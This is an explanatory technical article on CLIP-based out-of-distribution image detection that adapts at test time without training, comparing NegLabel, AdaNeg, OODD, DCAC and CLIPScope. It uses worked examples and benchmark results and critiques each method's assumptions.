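# Training-free test-time adaptation of image-text out-of-distribution detection on unlabeled streams

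## Detecting unfamiliar images with CLIP, and using the test images to do it better

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of finding images that show something outside a classifier's list of classes. A classifier built for dog breeds will assign a photograph of a bicycle to some breed, often with high confidence. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the listed classes, and out-of-distribution, or an outlier, if it belongs to none of them. A detector computes an OOD score for each image and compares it with a threshold. Despite the name, a higher score here means that the image is more likely to be ID. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), gives medical diagnosis and driving as examples of where detection matters. Software might mistake an unknown disease for a known one, or fail to hand control to a person when the scene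 is unfamiliar.

Most earlier detectors relied on a classifier trained on labelled images of the ID classes. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, made that training optional. It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which output vectors of the same length (512 numbers in the widely used B/16 version). Training on 400 million image-text pairs moved each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions, so the distance between an image vector and a text vector indicates how well the two match. To classify a photograph, a user puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", encodes the phrases, and picks the one whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

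With CLIP, "outlier" comes to mean an image whose subject is not on the user's list of class names, regardless of what CLIP was trained on, as Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*. CLIP's training data surely included many bicycles, but a bicycle is still an outlier if the list contains only dogs.

### From similarities to a score

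Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are. It is the cosine of the angle between them, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores their lengths. In CLIP the useful range is narrow. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, give typical values of about 0.3 for a matching image and text and about 0.1 for a pair that does not match.

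A softmax turns these cosine similarities into shares that add up to one. It divides each cosine by a constant τ, the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and divides by the total over all labels. If one label's cosine is 0.05 higher than another's, its share is 1.05 times as large at τ = 1 and 148 times as large at τ = 0.01. A low temperature therefore gives the closest labels nearly all of the total, while a high one leaves the shares almost equal.

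*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) proposes maximum concept matching (MCM), which applies a softmax to the image's cosine similarities with the ID class names and uses the largest resulting probability as the OOD score. An image much closer to one class than to the others scores high, and an image about equally close to all of them scores low.

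Ming and colleagues use a default softmax temperature of 1. With 100 classes, the threshold came out at about 0.011, barely above the 0.01 that equal shares would give. But detection depends only on how the scores rank the images, and at this temperature the softmax ranks them very nearly by how far the best cosine rises above the average one. The raw best cosine doesn't account for the average. On ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they set the threshold so that 95% of ID images passed. With that threshold, 69% of the outliers also passed under the raw cosine, and 43% under the softmax.

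Although CLIP maps images and text into one shared space, the text vector of a class name is a convenient but somewhat displaced stand-in for the class. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a theoretical argument that this vector generally does not lie where the best image-based representative of the class would.

### Adding words for everything else

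MCM uses only the ID names. Jiang and colleagues added a large set of negative labels, words unrelated to any ID class, so that similarity to them counts as evidence that an image is an outlier. Their method, NegLabel, is the base on which most of the later methods build. Let **v** be the vector of the image, **t**₁ to **t**_C the vectors of the C class names, and **t**_{C+1} to **t**_{C+M} those of the M negative labels. The score is the share of the softmax that falls on the class names:

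$$S(\mathbf{v})=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j=C+1}^{C+M} e^{\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_j)/\tau}}$$

with τ = 0.01. The numerator adds up all the classes, where MCM takes only the largest. Jiang and colleagues chose the sum because CLIP often confuses related classes, such as a husky and an Alaskan malamute, and that confusion should not count against an image that is plainly a dog.

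Take two classes, cat and dog, and two negative labels, boat and plant. The cosines below are invented but lie in CLIP's usual range.

| Image | cat | dog | boat | plant | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.999 |
| A ferry | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
| A brick wall | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

For the cat, dividing by τ = 0.01 gives exponents of 28, 24, 20 and 21. Only the differences matter, so we can scale the largest term to 1, which makes the others 0.0183, 0.0003 and 0.0009. The terms for the two classes add up to 1.0183 out of a total of 1.0196, a share of 0.999. At τ = 1, the same arithmetic would give the cat 0.51 and the ferry 0.49.

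The brick wall resembles none of the four words, but the small accidental lead of "dog" is enough to give it a score of 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept it as an ID image. If we replace "boat" with "masonry" and that word has a cosine of 0.25 with the wall, the score drops to 0.02, even though the image and CLIP are unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues chose negative labels from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a lexical database of English. They measured how far each word lies from the class names and kept the 10,000 farthest. They used the distance to the nearest 5% of classes instead of the single nearest, so that one odd class name could not rule out a good word. Each added word is another chance for an ID image to resemble a negative label by accident. To limit this risk, they split the words into 100 groups, computed the score in each group separately, and averaged the scores.

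The score also depends on the number of words in the list. With C classes and M words, an image equally similar to every label scores C/(C + M). For 1,000 classes, that is 0.09 against all 10,000 words at once and 0.91 against a group of 100. A threshold that works for one arrangement can therefore be useless for another.

### How researchers measure detection

Papers in this area commonly report FPR95 and AUROC, neither of which requires choosing a threshold in advance. FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images; lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier; higher is better, and random guessing gives 50%. For a fixed score such as NegLabel's, neither measure depends on how common outliers are, because each compares the scores of one group with those of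 the other. Both can depend on how common outliers are when the images already seen can change the score.

Both measures also leave out a practical difficulty in setting the threshold. Choosing one that accepts 95% of ID images requires a sample of images known to be ID, which a user with only a list of class names does not have.

Methods are usually tested on the ImageNet-1k benchmark, where the 1,000 ImageNet classes are ID and the outliers come from four other collections: iNaturalist (photographs of plants), SUN and Places (indoor and outdoor scenes), and Textures (close-ups of surfaces and patterns). Researchers normally report results for each collection and the average of the four. Miyai and colleagues warn that these outliers are far in meaning from the ImageNet classes, which may make them easy to tell apart.

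OpenOOD, a second benchmark, separates the easy cases from the hard ones. Near-OOD sets contain outliers that closely resemble the ID classes, and far-OOD sets contain outliers that clearly differ from them. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The grouping depends on the ID classes. When the ID set is CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 count as near-OOD and handwritten digits as far-OOD. NegLabel does much worse on the near-OOD sets. *AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) reports that its FPR95 on ImageNet is 69.45% for near-OOD and 23.73% for far-OOD.

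### Why a fixed word list falls short

NegLabel selects words from a dictionary using only the class names, so the same 10,000 words are used whether the outliers are ferns, kitchens or woven fabric. The average FPR95 on the four-set benchmark was 25.40% with the selected words, against 34.69% when Jiang and colleagues drew 10,000 words at random from the same dictionary. FPR95 was also higher with fewer or more selected words, at 36.14% with 1,000 and 31.67% with 50,000.

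The benefit is also uneven across outlier sets. Compared with MCM, negative labels cut FPR95 from 32.20% to 1.91% on iNaturalist, but only from 46.20% to 35.59% on Places and from 58.50% to 43.56% on Textures. Negative labels don't account for all of that spread, since MCM, which uses none, also does worst on Textures. But they removed more than nine tenths of the false positives on iNaturalist and only about a quarter on the other two sets. A dictionary with many good words for plants and few for surfaces would produce this pattern, though these figures alone do not prove that this is the cause.

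Zhang and Zhang measured the mismatch more directly, using a ratio that falls as a proxy (a vector that represents part of the outlier space) gets closer to the outliers' true names and farther from the ID names. With SUN as the outlier set, the ratio averaged 0.073 for NegLabel's words and 0.039 for proxies that drew on the test images. This is one outlier set, and a lower ratio does not guarantee better detection, but the comparison does trace the problem to the words. Zhang, Varma and colleagues (2026) also criticize the chosen words, arguing in *Activation Matters* that they may respond weakly to the outliers that actually occur. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* that a fixed list covers the space outside the ID classes only sparsely and does not change as the visual features drift.

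The test stream is the unlabeled sequence of ID images and outliers that arrives while the system is in use. Unlike the dictionary, it contains actual outliers. A method can presume that the lowest-scoring images are outliers and store their features as extra proxies, or use them to pick more suitable words. AdaNeg, for instance, keeps a memory bank of test-image features for this purpose.

The images in the stream have no labels, however, so adaptation has to start from the same score it is meant to improve. The brick wall in the example, which scored 0.73, would not enter the memory as an outlier, and a method with a loose enough rule would store it as an ID image. Adaptation can help with brick walls like this one only after some others have scored low on their own.

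### Earlier methods that learn during testing

*AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) was already using the stream before 2024. It named the setting "test-time OOD detection" and adapted the network itself, which was an ordinary image classifier rather than CLIP. AUTO computes the mean and standard deviation of the classifier's confidence on its training images and uses them to set an upper and a lower limit. When the classifier's confidence on a test image falls below the lower limit, AUTO presumes the image is an outlier and updates the network's last feature block with several steps of gradient descent to make its prediction for that image less confident.

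Training only on presumed outliers causes catastrophic forgetting, which worsens both detection and ordinary classification. AUTO guards against this in two ways. It keeps a small memory of one ID image per class and trains the network on these alongside each outlier. The memory starts with training images, which are replaced by test images that the network classifies confidently. AUTO also penalizes the network whenever its predicted class differs from that of a frozen copy of the original network.

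On CIFAR-100, in a stream that was half outliers, AUTO reduced ResNet-34's FPR95 from 83.53% with plain classifier confidence to 11.85%, and classification accuracy held steady. With WideResNet, FPR95 fell from 79.15% to 17.55%, but accuracy also fell, from 75.84% to 73.71%, so the safeguards did not fully prevent the loss of accuracy.

*Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RTL, a method that does not change the network. Across a batch of test images, the OOD scores of existing detectors are roughly a linear function of the network's features, as the same group first observed in *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). RTL fits that function by least squares. If **z**ᵢ is the feature vector of image *i* and sᵢ its original score, RTL finds the coefficients β that minimise the sum of (sᵢ − **z**ᵢ·β)² over the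 batch, then replaces each score with **z**ᵢ·β. An image whose original score was badly wrong gets a new score in line with those of images that have similar features. A variant, RTL++, first discards the images whose scores fit the line worst, and an online version handles images as they arrive.

Lu and colleagues classify methods by whether they change the network. They class AUTO as "model-optimization-based" and the 2022 forerunner of RTL as "model-optimization-free", along with AdaOOD and OODD, which keep banks or dictionaries of test features. They prefer the second group because some security-sensitive settings do not permit changes to a deployed model.

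The CLIP-based methods that store features or choose words belong on the same side, and they are called training-free in their papers. Strictly, the term means that gradient descent updates no parameters before or during testing, apart from CLIP's original training. The memory still changes during testing, and the scores change with it. RTL is a borderline case because it fits coefficients to the test data, though it solves for them in one step with a formula. Because CLIP's weights stay fixed, the kind of forgetting that affected AUTO cannot occur, and emptying the memory restores the original detector. A wrongly stored image can still distort later scores until it is removed.

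*TTL*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, proposes a method that still learns at test time. It learns descriptions of the outliers from the unlabeled stream instead of taking words from an outside list.

### Whether these methods are "zero-shot"

Most papers in this line also call their methods zero-shot, but the meaning of that term is less settled. Ming and colleagues used it for detectors that need the class names and a pre-trained model, with no training on ID images. Miyai and colleagues define it more strictly in their survey, where a zero-shot method uses no ID images "during both training and inference phases", and a method that uses a few ID images purely as references, without any training, is few-shot.

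AdaNeg stores the features of test images that it classifies as ID and uses them to score later images, so the definition, read literally, excludes it. Yet the same survey lists AdaNeg among the zero-shot, training-free methods, as Zhang and Zhang do in their own tables, and Lu and colleagues discuss it under zero-shot detection. The most likely explanation is an unstated distinction between ID images that a person has collected and labelled beforehand and ID images that appear unlabeled in the stream. That distinction is sensible, because a user of AdaNeg has to supply nothing beyond what NegLabel needs.

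Methods that share this label can use different amounts of information. NegLabel gives an image the same score regardless of when it arrives or how many other images there are. The score from a method with a memory depends on which images came before, so a table that lists both compares a detector that uses one test image with a detector that uses many. Fan and colleagues answered a version of this objection to RTL, which needs a batch of test images, by arguing that computing FPR95 and AUROC takes a batch anyway. This reply is weak because the evaluator uses the batch and its labels to grade the detector afterwards, and a fixed detector doesn't need a batch to score an image.

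## Storing test images as examples of outliers

AdaNeg keeps NegLabel's list of words and adds a table of stored image vectors. Each label has its own row, so on ImageNet the table has 1,000 rows for class names and 10,000 for negative labels. Each row has ten slots, all empty at the start. OODD, DCAC and CLIPScope also let earlier test images change the scores of later ones, but OODD keeps a single queue of vectors, DCAC keeps a small cache for each class, and CLIPScope keeps only a count.

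### How AdaNeg fills its memory

When an image arrives, AdaNeg computes its NegLabel score, then applies an admission rule with a threshold γ and a gap *g* to decide whether to store the image. It stores the image as an outlier if the score is below γ − *g*γ, stores it as ID if the score is at least γ + *g*(1 − γ), and otherwise does not store it. Zhang and Zhang set both γ and *g* to 0.5, so the cut-offs are 0.25 and 0.75.

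AdaNeg stores an admitted image in the row of the label it matches best on its own side of the list. In the earlier example with the words cat, dog, boat and plant, the ferry scored 0.0005, so its vector goes into the "boat" row. The cat scored 0.999 and goes into the "cat" row. The brick wall scored 0.73, just inside the gap, so AdaNeg does not store it. The row matters less than the side because the score compares the sum over all ID rows with the sum over all outlier rows, so a lighthouse in the "boat" row is still a useful example of an outlier.

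The cut-offs only make sense for one way of computing the NegLabel score. Zhang and Zhang write it as a single softmax over all 11,000 labels, whereas Jiang and colleagues averaged it over 100 groups of words. An image equally similar to every label would score 0.09 under the single softmax and 0.91 under the grouped score, so AdaNeg would store it as an outlier in the first case and as ID in the second.

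Once a row is full, a new image replaces the stored image whose score *S* has the highest entropy, but only if its own entropy is lower. The entropy is −*S* ln *S* − (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *S*), which is largest at *S* = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Every image in an outlier row scores below 0.25, where lower entropy means a lower score, so the row ends up with the ten lowest-scoring images that matched its label. An ID row ends up with the ten highest-scoring ones. The final contents therefore don't depend on the order of arrival, although the scores that AdaNeg gives along the way do. The rule can't detect confident mistakes, so an ID image that NegLabel scores at 0.001 can replace a true outlier that scored 0.1.

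The table holds 11,000 × 10 × 512 numbers, or 56.3 million. At four bytes each, they take up 215 MB, counting a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes. Zhang and Zhang report 214.75 MB and mention it as a minor limitation. AdaNeg reserves this space whether or not images fill it. The outlier rows alone have 100,000 slots, so the 40,000 outliers that Zhang and Zhang drew from SUN for one experiment could fill at most 40% of them. Because the table grows with the number of words, a small task can need more memory than a large one. For the CIFAR datasets, which have 10 or 100 classes, Zhang and Zhang used 70,000 negative labels, so the table takes about 1.4 GB.

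### How AdaNeg turns stored images into a score

The simplest way to use a row is to average it. AdaNeg adds the label's text vector to the stored image vectors and scales the sum to length one to get the row's proxy. Empty slots contain zeros, so the proxy of an empty row is just the text vector, and AdaNeg starts out identical to NegLabel. Replacing the text vectors in NegLabel's formula with these proxies gives what Zhang and Zhang call the task-adaptive score.

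Their preferred version weights the vectors in each row by their similarity to the current image. If **v** is the current image and **m**₁, **m**₂ and so on are the vectors in row *i*, including the text vector, the proxy is

$$\mathbf{c}_i=\operatorname{normalize}\Big(\sum_{l} e^{-\beta\,(1-\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{m}_l))}\,\mathbf{m}_l\Big),\qquad \beta=5.5$$

A vector identical to the image has weight 1. At a cosine of 0.7 the weight is 0.19, and at 0.2 it is 0.012. Each test image therefore has its own set of proxies, which lean towards the stored images that look most like it. AdaNeg puts these into NegLabel's formula to obtain a sample-adaptive score, *S*_sa, and the final score is

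$$S = S_{\text{NegLabel}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{sa}}$$

Suppose the memory holds only the ferry and the cat, and two harder photographs arrive: a canoe on a roof rack and a cat asleep in a flowerpot. The canoe has text cosines of 0.20 with "cat", 0.21 with "dog", 0.21 with "boat" and 0.19 with "plant". The sleeping cat's cosines, in the same order, are 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.21. Both images get a NegLabel score of 0.546, so comparing them with the text labels alone cannot separate them, and AdaNeg stores neither.

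The canoe and the sleeping cat differ in how much they resemble the stored photographs. In these also invented values, the canoe has a cosine of 0.65 with the ferry and 0.50 with the stored cat, while the sleeping cat has 0.75 with the stored cat and 0.48 with the ferry. They are higher than the text cosines because CLIP usually places two photographs closer together than either is to any phrase. For the canoe, the ferry's vector has a weight of 0.146 in the "boat" row and the word itself has 0.013, so the proxy is almost entirely the ferry.

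| Image | NegLabel score | Cosine with "cat" proxy | Cosine with "boat" proxy | Sample-adaptive score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canoe | 0.546 | 0.503 | 0.651 | 0.000 | 0.546 |
| Sleeping cat | 0.546 | 0.749 | 0.483 | 1.000 | 0.646 |

The empty rows for "dog" and "plant" stay at cosines of about 0.2 and have practically no influence, because at a temperature of 0.01 a label whose cosine is lower by 0.3 or more gets almost no share. Once a few rows contain photographs, the sample-adaptive score depends almost entirely on those rows.

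The stored images can add at most 0.1 to a score, but this can affect the ranking because the NegLabel score, which uses only words, cannot exceed 1. For example, an ID image with a NegLabel score of 0.92 and a sample-adaptive score of 1 reaches 1.02, which is higher than any outlier with a sample-adaptive score of 0 can reach. The stored images therefore largely determine the ranking among images with NegLabel scores above 0.9.

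Zhang and Zhang tested the parts separately on OpenOOD, with ImageNet as the ID set. On the far-OOD sets, NegLabel has an AUROC of 94.85%, the averaged proxies alone 96.20% and the weighted proxies alone 96.35%, so most of the gain comes from storing images and the weighting adds little. On the near-OOD sets, the three values are 75.18%, 75.76% and 76.03%. Adding the NegLabel score to the weighted proxies raises near-OOD AUROC to 76.70%. This full method's far-OOD AUROC is 96.63% in the ablation but 96.43% in the main results, which is no better than the 96.45% for NegLabel combined with the averaged proxies.

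In the steps that Zhang and Zhang list, AdaNeg stores an image before scoring it, which limits how much the memory can correct. A stored image is its own closest match, with a cosine and weight of 1. This usually pushes the sample-adaptive score close to 0 for an image stored as an outlier and close to 1 for an image stored as ID. Suppose a difficult outlier has a NegLabel score of 0.94 and looks most like "dog". If the "dog" row has a free slot, AdaNeg stores the image as a dog and gives it the full bonus of 0.1. If ten higher-scoring dogs already fill the row, AdaNeg doesn't store the image and compares it only with real dogs and stored outliers, so it may lose the bonus. The memory can therefore override NegLabel only for images in the gap and for images that fail to enter a full row.

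A wider gap helps on far-OOD sets because it keeps the stored examples purer, but it also excludes the many near-OOD outliers that get middling scores, so a narrower gap works better on near-OOD sets. Zhang and Zhang use a gap of 0.5 throughout because a user does not know in advance which kind of outlier will arrive. A variant called AdaGap adjusts the gap to the estimated mix of ID images and outliers. They also found that thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 work well, longer rows help, and the weight of the sample-adaptive score can range from 0.01 to 1 without much effect.

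The memory is useful long before it is full. With 500 ID images and 400 outliers from SUN, AdaNeg's FPR95 was 10.12%, against 20.44% for NegLabel. With 100 times as many images, the figures were 9.50% and 20.53%, so AdaNeg achieved nearly all of its gain with at most 400 outliers to store. SUN contains only scenes, so a few hundred examples may represent it well, but a more varied set of outliers could need more.

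### OODD: a queue of the least familiar images

AdaNeg requires words to decide what to store. In *OODD*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead use an ordinary image classifier and its training images. They take four random crops of each training image and keep the one on which the classifier is most confident. From these, they keep the half in each class with the highest confidence. The feature vectors of the remaining crops form an ID dictionary, which has about 640,000 vectors for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

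OODD's first score for a test image, *S*_in, measures the image's similarity to this dictionary. On ImageNet, it is the 100th largest of the image's cosine similarities to the dictionary's vectors. An image scores high only if it resembles at least 100 training crops, so a few unusual crops cannot give it a high score.

The test images with the lowest *S*_in go into a priority queue, a list that stays sorted by score, with 2,048 places on ImageNet. The most familiar member stands at the front. When the queue is full, a new image enters only if its *S*_in is lower than that of the front image, which then leaves. OODD also compares each test image with the queue and takes the fifth-largest cosine. The final score is

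$$S=\cos_{(100)}(\text{image, ID dictionary})-\cos_{(5)}(\text{image, queue})$$

Suppose the 100th-largest cosine with the dictionary is 0.62 for an outlier and 0.60 for an unusual ID image. This score alone wrongly ranks the outlier above the ID image. Subtracting their fifth-largest cosines with the queue, 0.71 and 0.48, gives final scores of −0.09 and 0.12, which puts them in the right order. A single wrongly stored image has little effect because the score uses the fifth-largest cosine with the queue instead of the largest.

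Unlike AdaNeg, OODD has no absolute cut-off for adding images to its queue. The queue accepts any image until it is full, and then keeps the least familiar images seen so far, even if none are outliers. Yang and colleagues study the early phase of testing with a stream of 10,000 ID images and 100 outliers. A queue of 2,048 that started empty would contain at least 1,948 ID images by the end of that stream. Yang and colleagues also varied the queue's length and found that detection got worse when the queue was very long, because ID images accumulated in it.

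The first scores are unreliable if the queue starts empty, so OODD begins with artificial outliers. To select them, it reverses the procedure for the ID dictionary and takes the crops of training images on which the classifier is least confident. One such crop might be a patch of lawn from a photograph of a dog. Some of these crops go into the queue, where test images can replace them. Others form a fixed bank, which holds 128 crops on ImageNet.

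Yang and colleagues tested the components on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They started with a plain nearest-neighbour score against the training images.

| Components | Near-OOD FPR95 (%) | Far-OOD FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain nearest-neighbour score | 60.57 | 30.35 |
| With the selected ID crops only | 58.92 | 26.97 |
| With the queue only | 53.85 | 21.47 |
| With the fixed bank only | 59.14 | 37.09 |
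| With all three | 53.70 | 20.89 |

The queue accounts for almost all of the improvement. Used alone, the fixed bank raises far-OOD FPR95 by nearly seven points, which suggests that poor crops of ID images do not represent distant outliers well.

Starting OODD with crops instead of an empty store makes little difference by the end of a test. On ImageNet-1k, far-OOD FPR95 was 27.63% with crops and 28.79% without them. On CIFAR-100, results were slightly worse with crops, at 24.74% against 24.33%. But in the stream with 100 outliers, the crops gave the steadiest AUROC over the first ten batches. Yang and colleagues also tried starting with a few real outliers of the same kind as the test outliers, which lowered far-OOD FPR95 on ImageNet-1k to 23.54%. A user would rarely have such images, so this result mainly indicates how much better the starting examples could be.

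### OODD on top of CLIP

Most of the experiments in OODD use classifiers trained on the ID classes. Yang and colleagues cover the CLIP version in two sentences and a table of results. Adding OODD to MCM lowers FPR95 on Textures from 57.77% to 30.69%. On Places it makes almost no difference to FPR95 (44.69% and 44.76%), and AUROC falls from 89.77% to 87.10%. Adding OODD to NegLabel lowers FPR95 on all four outlier sets.

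Yang and colleagues do not explain how the combination works, including which score fills the queue, whether the CLIP version uses the dictionary of ID training images, whether the queue starts with crops, and how to combine a NegLabel score, which runs from 0 to 1, with a cosine. The most natural reading is that MCM or NegLabel replaces *S*_in, both for choosing the images and in the final score, because they describe using several other scores to find likely outliers in their non-CLIP experiments. On that reading, the CLIP version could work without any ID images if it started with an empty queue. But anyone reproducing it would have to guess, and would not know whether the published results depend on training images.

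The name OODD is also ambiguous in later comparisons. *DCAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists OODD among the CLIP methods and reports the figures for its MCM version, which are worse than those for its NegLabel version.

### DCAC: one cache per predicted class

DCAC is based on the observation that when a classifier assigns several outliers to the same ID class, those outliers tend to look more like each other than like real members of the class. If the outliers are landscapes, for example, many of them end up in ID classes that show scenery. Wu and colleagues divided the outliers assigned to each class into confident and unconfident cases. On average, the unconfident ones were more similar to the confident ones than to the ID images of that class, both for CLIP and for a ResNet-50 classifier. The unconfident outliers are easier to detect, so they can be used to help detect the confident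 ones.

DCAC keeps a separate cache for each ID class, which holds up to 20 images on ImageNet. For each test image, it computes the entropy of the softmax over the ID classes, which is high when several classes share the probability. AdaNeg instead uses the entropy of the binary choice between ID and outlier. If an image's entropy exceeds a cut-off, DCAC stores the image and its class probabilities in the cache of its predicted class, but uses only the 20 largest probabilities. When a cache is full, a new image replaces the oldest.

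The caches then correct the logits, the raw class scores that go into the softmax. Let *z*_c be the logit of class *c* for the current image **v**, and let stored image *n* have feature vector **f**_n and probability *p*_n(*c*) for that class. The corrected logit is

$$\hat z_c = z_c-0.9\sum_{n}p_n(c)\,\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{f}_n)$$

The sum runs over the stored images of all classes. Any score that uses logits, such as MCM's, can then be computed from the corrected logits. For a method with negative labels, DCAC corrects only the logits of the ID classes.

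For example, CLIP might assign a photograph of a mountain road, an outlier, to the class "valley". One stored landscape with a probability of 0.4 for "valley" and a cosine of 0.8 with the photograph lowers the photograph's "valley" logit by 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288. A photograph of a real valley, with a cosine of 0.6 to the same stored image, loses 0.216. With 20 such stored images, the losses are 5.76 and 4.32. The correction also lowers the logits of ID images, so it improves detection only to the extent that outliers lose more. It is a sum, not an average, so it grows as the caches fill, which may partly explain why performance was unstable over the first ten batches in Wu and colleagues' tests.

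DCAC sets its entropy cut-off at the 95th percentile of the entropies of the ID training images. This requires a sample of ID images but no labels, so DCAC is training-free but not zero-shot, even on top of CLIP. If the test images resemble the training images, about 5% of ID images will exceed the cut-off. In a stream with 50,000 ID images, about 2,500 of them would therefore enter the caches at some point. Many of these will probably be photographs that fit two related classes, such as husky and malamute, a kind of confusion that NegLabel avoids penalising.

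Wu and colleagues tested four ways to initialize the caches, using MCM on ImageNet-1k with the usual far-OOD sets. Empty caches gave an FPR95 of 24.25%, crops of ID training images (OODD's method) gave 25.76%, outliers from an unrelated dataset gave 24.73%, and real test outliers gave 21.53%. Starting empty was the least stable option in the early batches, but by the end it had beaten every option except real test outliers, which a user could not realistically choose. They suggest that crops may bring ID content into the caches.

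Wu and colleagues also compared rules for discarding images, using a stream whose outliers changed from Textures to iNaturalist, then SUN, then Places. Dropping the oldest image worked better than dropping the one with the highest or lowest entropy, because the entropy rules kept some images for a long time. In the same stream, separate caches of 20 images per class did better than one shared cache of 20,000. They explain that a long run of landscapes from Places can fill a shared cache, and these stored images no longer help when the outliers change to plants. With separate caches, landscapes can fill only those of the classes they resemble.

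Limiting the cache size also keeps memory use and processing time down. Full caches on ImageNet hold 20,000 vectors of 512 numbers and 20,000 lists of 1,000 probabilities, about 120 MB at four bytes per number. Wu and colleagues report 134 MB with CLIP and a drop in speed from 523 to 511 images per second. AdaNeg slows processing more, from NegLabel's 592 images per second to 476, though on different hardware.

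### CLIPScope: counting predictions

Later comparisons often list CLIPScope beside AdaNeg and OODD as a test-time adaptation method, although it stores no images at all. Fu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPScope*, keep one counter for each ID class. Every test image, whether ID or outlier, adds one to the counter of the class whose name it matches best. All counters start at one. The score of a new image is

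$$S=\frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_0}$$

where *p*₁ is the largest softmax share among the ID classes alone, *p*₂ is the NegLabel score without groups, and *p*₀ is the predicted class's share of all the counts so far. An image that falls into a popular class therefore gets a lower score. CLIPScope updates the counter after scoring the image, so an image never affects its own score, as it can in AdaNeg and DCAC.

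The division comes from Bayes' rule. The probability that an image is ID, given that CLIP assigned it to a certain class, equals the share of ID images that CLIP assigns to that class, times the overall share of ID images, divided by the share of all images that CLIP assigns to that class. If the ID images are spread evenly over the classes, only the divisor differs between classes, and the counters estimate it.

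Suppose a stream contains 50 ID images from each of 1,000 classes, plus 10,000 outliers. CLIP assigns 2,000 of the outliers, all landscapes, to "valley" and spreads the rest evenly across the classes. The counter for "valley" ends at about 2,050 and a typical counter at about 59, so a landscape needs a numerator about 35 times as large to match the score of an image in a typical class. The same penalty applies to the 50 real valleys, but they make up only 0.1% of the ID images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images can still reject all of them.

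Fu and colleagues justify the method with a lemma that outliers fall into the classes in the same proportions as images in general. The proof assumes that every class has the same share of outliers, in which case an image's predicted class would give no information about whether it is an outlier. But their data show that the share varies greatly between classes, and the counters help because of this variation.

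An uneven supply of ID images should therefore make detection worse, since a counter can't distinguish a class that attracts outliers from one that is common. Fu and colleagues tested this by keeping all 1,000 class names while drawing ID images from only some of the classes. With 100 classes, FPR95 rose from 18.88% to 23.66% and AUROC fell from 96.05% to 93.32%. With 10 classes, FPR95 was slightly better than with all 1,000, at 17.63%, but AUROC was worse, at 94.92%. These tests still drew evenly from the remaining classes. A stream in which a few classes are much more common than others, as in most real uses, would be a harder test.

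The counters contribute most of the method's performance. The following figures average Fu and colleagues' results over the four standard outlier sets.

| Numerator of the score | FPR95 without counters (%) | FPR95 with counters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ (ID class names only) | 61.6 | 22.2 |
| *p*₂ (with negative labels) | 43.1 | 23.0 |
| *p*₁*p*₂ | 35.4 | 20.9 |

With the counters, class names alone do about as well as class names plus 10,000 negative labels. The first row may make the method look better than it is, because the same four results for *p*₁/*p*₀ appear in another of the paper's tables, which covers streams where all the outliers come first. That order suits CLIPScope best. The full method's 20.9% comes from randomly ordered streams.

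CLIPScope also chooses its negative labels differently from NegLabel. Half are the WordNet nouns farthest from the class names, and the other half are the nearest, which can include synonyms of the classes. Average FPR95 rose to 24.2% with only the farthest words and to 21.6% with only the nearest. Fu and colleagues then added all 1,000 class names to the negative labels, which should make the score less reliable. Average FPR95 hardly changed, at 20.4%, presumably because *p*₁ and the counters do not use negative labels and the class names were a small share of the 11,000 words.

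### How the four memories differ

The table uses the settings for ImageNet.

| Method | What it stores | What it admits | What it discards | ID data needed beyond class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaNeg | Up to 10 image vectors for each class name and negative label | Images with a NegLabel score below 0.25 (as outliers) or of at least 0.75 (as ID) | The image in a full row whose score is closest to 0.5 | None |
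| OODD | A queue of 2,048 image vectors, 128 fixed crops and a dictionary of ID crops | Any image while there is room, then any image less familiar than the front of the queue | The most familiar image in the queue | Training images, for the dictionary and the starting stock; unclear for the CLIP version |
| DCAC | Up to 20 image vectors for each class, with their class probabilities | Images whose entropy is above the cut-off | The oldest image in the class's cache | Training images, to set the cut-off |
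| CLIPScope | One count for each class | Every image | Nothing | None |

Of the four methods, only AdaNeg stores test images as examples of ID classes. OODD and DCAC store only presumed outliers, and CLIPScope counts test images without separating ID images from outliers.

All four methods use fixed-score admission, which means that the memory cannot change the score that decides whether an image is stored. AdaNeg uses the NegLabel score, OODD uses the similarity to the ID dictionary, DCAC uses the entropy before correction, and CLIPScope uses the nearest class name. An image stored by mistake can distort the final scores of later images and take a slot that a better example would have filled, but it cannot change their admission scores.

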